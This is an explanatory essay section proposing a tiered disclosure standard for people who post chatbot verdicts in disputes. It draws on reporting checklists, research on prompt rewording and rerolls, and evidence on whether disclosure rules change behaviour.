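*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) introduced GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist for studies that use language models. Researchers who follow it report the exact model version, the date, the prompt and the settings. They also disclose their funding and any other ties, whether the model had any memory of earlier sessions, and how people checked its output.

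The team chose the items through a Delphi study, in which experts vote in several rounds. In the final round, 80 experts voted on 22 items, and an item needed more than two-thirds of the votes. Feuerriegel and colleagues kept the rejected items as optional extras. These are the votes on the items most relevant to a dispute:

| Item | Votes to include | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and date | 100% | Required |
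| Exact prompts | 98.8% | Required |
| Settings, including number of runs | 93.8% | Required |
| Memory of earlier sessions | 78.8% | Required |
| Funding and other ties | 72.5% | Required |
| Conversation transcripts | 66.2% | Optional |
| Reasons for choosing the model | 53.8% | Optional |
| Comparison with other models or methods | 48.8% | Optional |
| Reasons for the prompt's design | 36.2% | Optional |

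Transcripts missed the threshold by one vote. Several experts told the team informally that they had rejected items they considered valuable but relevant only to some studies. But in a public dispute, the transcript and the comparison with other models are among the most useful things a claimant can publish.

The required items also allow selective reporting. The checklist includes the number of runs only as an example of a setting, so a researcher could report ten runs of the final prompt and leave out forty runs of earlier prompts. Researchers have begun to use the checklist anyway, and *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a copy.

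Other guidance covers the missing runs. Lin, who wrote a six-stage workflow for psychologists, tells researchers to disclose the prompts they abandoned and save every raw reply. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, want researchers to record every step that led to the final prompt and to preregister prompts where they can. They coin the term PARKing ("Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes") for rewording a prompt until the result fits the hypothesis. A claimant who keeps rephrasing the congestion-charge question until the chatbot agrees is doing the same thing.

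Lin also argues that bolder claims need more evidence. A researcher who uses a model to sort texts has less to prove than one who says the model works like a human mind. Similarly, someone who posts a verdict to tease a friend should have to disclose less than someone who uses one to accuse an official of lying.

All this guidance is written for researchers who submit a methods section to a reviewer. It doesn't account for an opponent, so it doesn't cover disclosing who wrote the other side's case or whether both sides had equal space. It also relies on people checking the model's output, which they can't do in the usual way when they disagree about the right answer.

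### Approved lists and challenges

In an article for Wolters Kluwer, the Kleros researchers adapt four safeguards from arbitration. Institutions would keep lists of approved models, and the case record would name the model and version used. Either party could challenge a model whose known leaning raises a reasonable suspicion of imbalance. Panels of models would replace single models.

These proposals are for disputes in which an institution runs the procedure. An argument on social media has no institution to keep a list or hear a challenge. The proposals also barely address rerolls or the wording of the question, and the researchers leave open who should maintain the list and who may object.

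An approved list doesn't stop a claimant from choosing the most helpful model on it. If five approved models each rule for 30% of false claims and err independently, a claimant who can try them all has an 83% chance of finding one that supports a false claim. Drawing one model at random reduces that chance to 30%. The Kleros researchers select their human jurors at random and praise ancient Athens for filling its courts that way.

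Challenges are harder to design. Win counts like those in the Kleros cases can't show which model was unfair, and a party could challenge every model that ruled against it. A simpler rule, similar to one used in choosing American juries, would let each side strike one model from the list without giving a reason. Both sides would have to do this before any model received the case, and the draw would then be made from the remaining models.

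### A standard in three levels

The standard in the next table combines these four sources with the research on rerolls, order effects and panels. Nobody has tested it, but it has precedents in research. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) separates what researchers must report from what they should report. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, suggest mandatory, recommended and optional categories.

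Each level includes everything in the levels above it.

| Level | What the claimant provides | Degree of freedom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Casual post | The full prompt, word for word | Slanted wording, an assigned role, a forced choice or a convenient burden of proof |
| Casual post | The model, its version if shown, the date, and whether memory and web search were on | Choice of model and settings |
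| Casual post | The number of tries and how many went each way | Rerolling or rewording until a win |
| Casual post | A link to the whole conversation | Earlier messages, one-sided documents and objections to a ruling |
| Published argument | Every run, including abandoned prompts and unusable replies | Leaving out defeats and hedged answers |
| Published argument | Results with each side's case first | Order of the sides |
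| Published argument | Results from more than one model | Relying on one model's leaning |
| Published argument | The claimant's stake, and who wrote and chose the material | Hidden reasons to search for a win or tilt the file |
| Money or reputation at stake | A plan both sides sign before the first run | Changing the question, file or stopping rule after seeing a result |
| Money or reputation at stake | A third party who draws the model and runs it | Extra official runs, and edited replies |
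| Money or reputation at stake | An archived log of every prompt and raw reply, with times and model identifiers | Losing or altering records |

A try should mean any submission of the dispute to any model, in any wording, by the claimant or someone helping them. Otherwise a claimant could ask four chatbots, post the reply from the fourth and call it a first try.

The level of disclosure depends on the verdict's possible consequences, not on where it appears. A one-line post that uses a chatbot to call a named person a fraud could damage that person's reputation, so the poster should follow the strictest level or not post it. Disclosure at the first two levels shows readers the claimant's choices but doesn't prevent them. Only the signed plan and the third party take some choices away from the claimant.

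### The screenshot, before and after

The original congestion-charge screenshot shows a question and a favourable answer. With the example arbiter used earlier, a reader who starts at 50% and assumes the claimant asked once should move to 70%. If the claimant asked five times and posted the best answer, the reader should move only to 55%.

A casual post that met the standard might say:

> I asked this chatbot on 9 January whether the congestion charge reduced traffic deaths. The picture shows the exact prompt and the model version. Memory was off and web search was on. I asked five times, using two models and three wordings. Two answers favoured the charge and three didn't. Here are links to all five conversations.

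If the tries are independent, two wins and three losses have a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, so a reader who started at 50% should move to 30%. The post contains the same favourable answer as before, but with the other four results included, it counts against the claim.

Suppose the claimant instead writes a newsletter article, and runs each of three models ten times, five with each side's case first. The models favour the claimant in nine, six and two runs. The claimant could truthfully report only the majority, 17 out of 30, but the article gives each model's count. Readers can therefore see that the result depends heavily on the model and that the screenshot came from the most favourable one. The article also states that the claimant works for a group that campaigned for the charge, and that the file contained only the city's own figures. An opponent can then ask what happens when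 the file includes the national report on falling traffic deaths.

If the two disputants had bet money on the answer, they would sign a plan like the January one described earlier and have a neutral person run it. That person should make sure no software is storing replies. Lin warns that some custom programs save an answer and return it when they receive the same question again, so ten apparent runs could be ten copies of one reply.

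Judge Newsom's opinion on "physically restrained" came close to the middle level of disclosure. According to *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025), it named the three chatbots, gave the number of runs, and reported that the definitions consistently required bodily contact or a physical device. Readers could therefore see how stable the answers were, but not whether a differently worded prompt would have changed them.

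### Do disclosure rules change what people do?

Much of the evidence on disclosure from scientific publishing is discouraging. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had policies on AI-assisted writing, nearly all of which required disclosure. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed AI assistance with writing. In early 2025, statistical signs of AI writing were about 40 times as common as disclosures.

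Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy, roughly the share of journals that had one. If the policies had strongly encouraged disclosure, that figure should have been higher. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% of papers in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) notes that the study can't show whether policies caused the increase. Some policies may also have been too new to have much effect, and He and Bu's sample overrepresents open-access publishers.

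Computer science conferences get many more disclosures. Mohapatra and Pruthi found statements in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 and 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026, two conferences with established policies. They also surveyed 109 computer scientists, who considered disclosure most necessary when a model helped with research design or when people had little involvement, but the statements mostly reported polishing text and editing code. Participants expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR ones did not say that they did.

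None of the policies from the four major computer science societies specified which details to include. That may explain part of the mismatch, and it is a reason to ask claimants explicitly how many times they queried the chatbot. If asked only for "transparency", they could name the chatbot and leave out the verdicts that went against them.

Medical and biological journals have used detailed checklists for much longer. Hair, Macleod and colleagues tested one at the journal *PLOS ONE* in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (2019). They randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts about animal research either to the normal process or to a group whose authors were asked to complete the standard reporting checklist, ARRIVE. No accepted manuscript in either group met all the requirements. Only one of the checklist's 38 parts improved, with the share of papers that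 properly described how the animals were kept rising from 52% to 74%.

Full compliance with 38 requirements is a demanding test, but it is harder to excuse that reporting improved on almost none of them individually. The journal's staff did not compare the completed checklists with the manuscripts. Hair and colleagues mention that reporting improved more at ten *Nature* journals that made a checklist compulsory for revised papers than at comparison journals, although this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

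According to *TRIPOD statement*, reporting of randomised trials and diagnostic studies improved modestly after guidelines appeared, but there was no clear improvement for observational studies or prognostic markers. Feuerriegel and colleagues accept that people can fill in any checklist mechanically, but defend theirs as a reminder because researchers often omit even the exact prompt or model version.

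A reminder to disclose other tries may help a claimant who didn't think to mention them, but it will do little about one who wants to hide them. Social media also has no editor to send back an incomplete post.

### What disclosure can't fix

Nobody can check whether a claimant made tries that went unreported. Suppose that four in five claimants ask once and report the result honestly, while the rest secretly ask up to ten times and report any win as a first try. About 76% of claimants with true claims and 43% of those with false ones will then report a favourable first try. The likelihood ratio of such a report is 1.75, compared with 2.33 if everyone were honest. It falls further if people with weak claims cheat more often.

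Chatbot companies hold the logs, so they could help readers rely less on self-report. They could automatically label shared conversations with the exact model version, the date and whether memory was on. The label could also show how many similar questions the account had asked. A determined claimant could use a second account, and many users would dislike having their questions counted, but the label would supply details that people carelessly leave out.

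A careful-looking disclosure can also make a weak verdict seem stronger. In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (2018), Blanco, Biggane and colleagues examined 12 medical trials submitted with a completed reporting checklist. Six used the wrong version of the checklist. Of the other six, only one had a checklist that fully matched the published paper. They suspect that a completed checklist falsely reassures editors and reviewers, but they did not test this, and the sample was small.

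By contrast, *The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments in which people placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't disclose it. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that, after disclosure, trust fell by 16% among students whose professor used AI for grading and by 20% among clients of graphic designers. The Darden School of Business's *AI disclosure dilemma* reports that labelling a news story "AI-generated" lowered trust by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false.

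These penalties may not apply to AI verdicts, because the claimant wants everyone to know that a chatbot gave the ruling. But readers in the news experiment marked down true and false stories alike, and readers of a verdict may likewise react to seeing a long disclosure without using what is in it. Stating the number of favourable tries in the first sentence, as in "two of five tries favoured me", makes it harder to miss.

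Disclosure hurts honest claimants most. Someone who reports two wins in five lowers an undecided reader to 30%, while a rival who posts only a winning screenshot may raise the same reader to 70%. Schilke and Reimann's findings suggest that being exposed later loses even more trust than disclosing, according to the University of Arizona, but that is a weak deterrent when exposure is unlikely. Readers can reduce the unfairness by assuming ten tries when a claimant gives no count, which would leave them at 51%. A claimant who won on the first try then has a reason to say so.

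Publishing everything also helps people rehearse. A company that handles thousands of complaints can study the logs of past rulings and learn which arguments work on a model, while a customer with one complaint is unlikely to do so. In a single dispute, such as the one over the congestion charge, the parties can avoid most of this by publishing the log only after the ruling. That doesn't work for an arbiter that hears similar cases every week, because people can use each published log to prepare for the next case. Picking a different model at random for each case would make the logs less useful for rehearsal. Keeping the logs secret would also limit rehearsal, but it would prevent outsiders from spotting a biased arbiter.

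### The case for not asking a model

Kosch and Feger think better disclosure addresses the wrong problem. They argue that statistical tests are neutral tools that researchers may misuse, but language models carry biases from their training, so even someone who follows every guideline can get a slanted result. They recommend a "just don't do it" attitude wherever an established method can do the job, and advise against using models for work that requires impartial interpretation.

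In the congestion-charge dispute, established methods can answer much of the question. Anyone can calculate whether a fall of eight deaths could easily be chance, and a statistician can compare the city with similar ones that had no charge. The disputants can inspect those calculations directly. If they also had a chatbot's ruling on the same figures, they could argue about the ruling as well, even if it were fully disclosed.

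The case against asking a model is also strong when the dispute is about values. If the question is whether the city *should* charge drivers, the verdict depends on how the model weighs a saved life against a longer journey for someone who can't afford the charge. Even a perfect log of which words produced the verdict wouldn't give anyone a reason to accept that weighting.

Scher argues that a judge's private query to a chatbot may count as an ex parte communication, in which a judge discusses a case with someone while the parties are absent. Ethics rules restrict these communications. Disclosing the query in the final opinion would be too late for the parties to respond. They could respond if the judge showed them the question and the chatbot's reply before ruling.

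Scher also tested GPT-4 Turbo on eight federal appeals cases, and in four of them the model disagreed with the court about whether a legal text was ambiguous. Eight cases are too few to establish an error rate, and the court could be wrong, so the ethical argument is the stronger of the two.

Kosch and Feger wrote about data analysis by researchers, who usually have other methods available. Two neighbours arguing about a fence may have no affordable alternative to more arguing. A model's outside view could help them if they treat it as a suggestion, and a blanket rule against asking would remove that option. Kosch and Feger's advice is most convincing when a claimant uses a chatbot to avoid a calculation or a source that could settle the point.

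### Rerunning the question

Anyone who doubts a published verdict can ask the model the same question again, so a defender of AI verdicts might argue that disclosure is unnecessary. Asking again does work well when a claimant has rerun a prompt until it gave the verdict they wanted. If the configuration gives that verdict in only 13.6% of runs, an opponent who runs the published prompt five times has a 98% chance of getting mostly contrary verdicts.

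The check depends on disclosure, because the opponent needs the exact prompt, the documents and the model. Even with those, the opponent may not be running the same test. Feuerriegel and colleagues point out that the same model can behave differently in an app and through the developer interface, because the hidden instructions differ. Lin cites a study in which GPT-4's performance on several tests changed substantially between its March and June 2023 versions. If an opponent gets a different verdict three months later, the claimant can blame an update, and without an archived log nobody can tell who is right.

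A successful rerun is only limited evidence for a verdict, because a configuration chosen for its result may give everyone the same verdict. The opponent should therefore also rerun it with a change that ought not to matter, such as reversing the order of the sides, and then add any document the claimant left out.

People who rerun a question can also be selective about what they publish. Suppose the claimant's verdict is the usual one and appears in 86.4% of runs. If ten critics each ask once, there is a 77% chance that at least one gets the opposite verdict. That critic can post a screenshot as a counterexample, while critics who got the usual verdict have little reason to post theirs. Anyone who publishes a rerun should follow the same rules as the claimant, starting with disclosing the number of tries.
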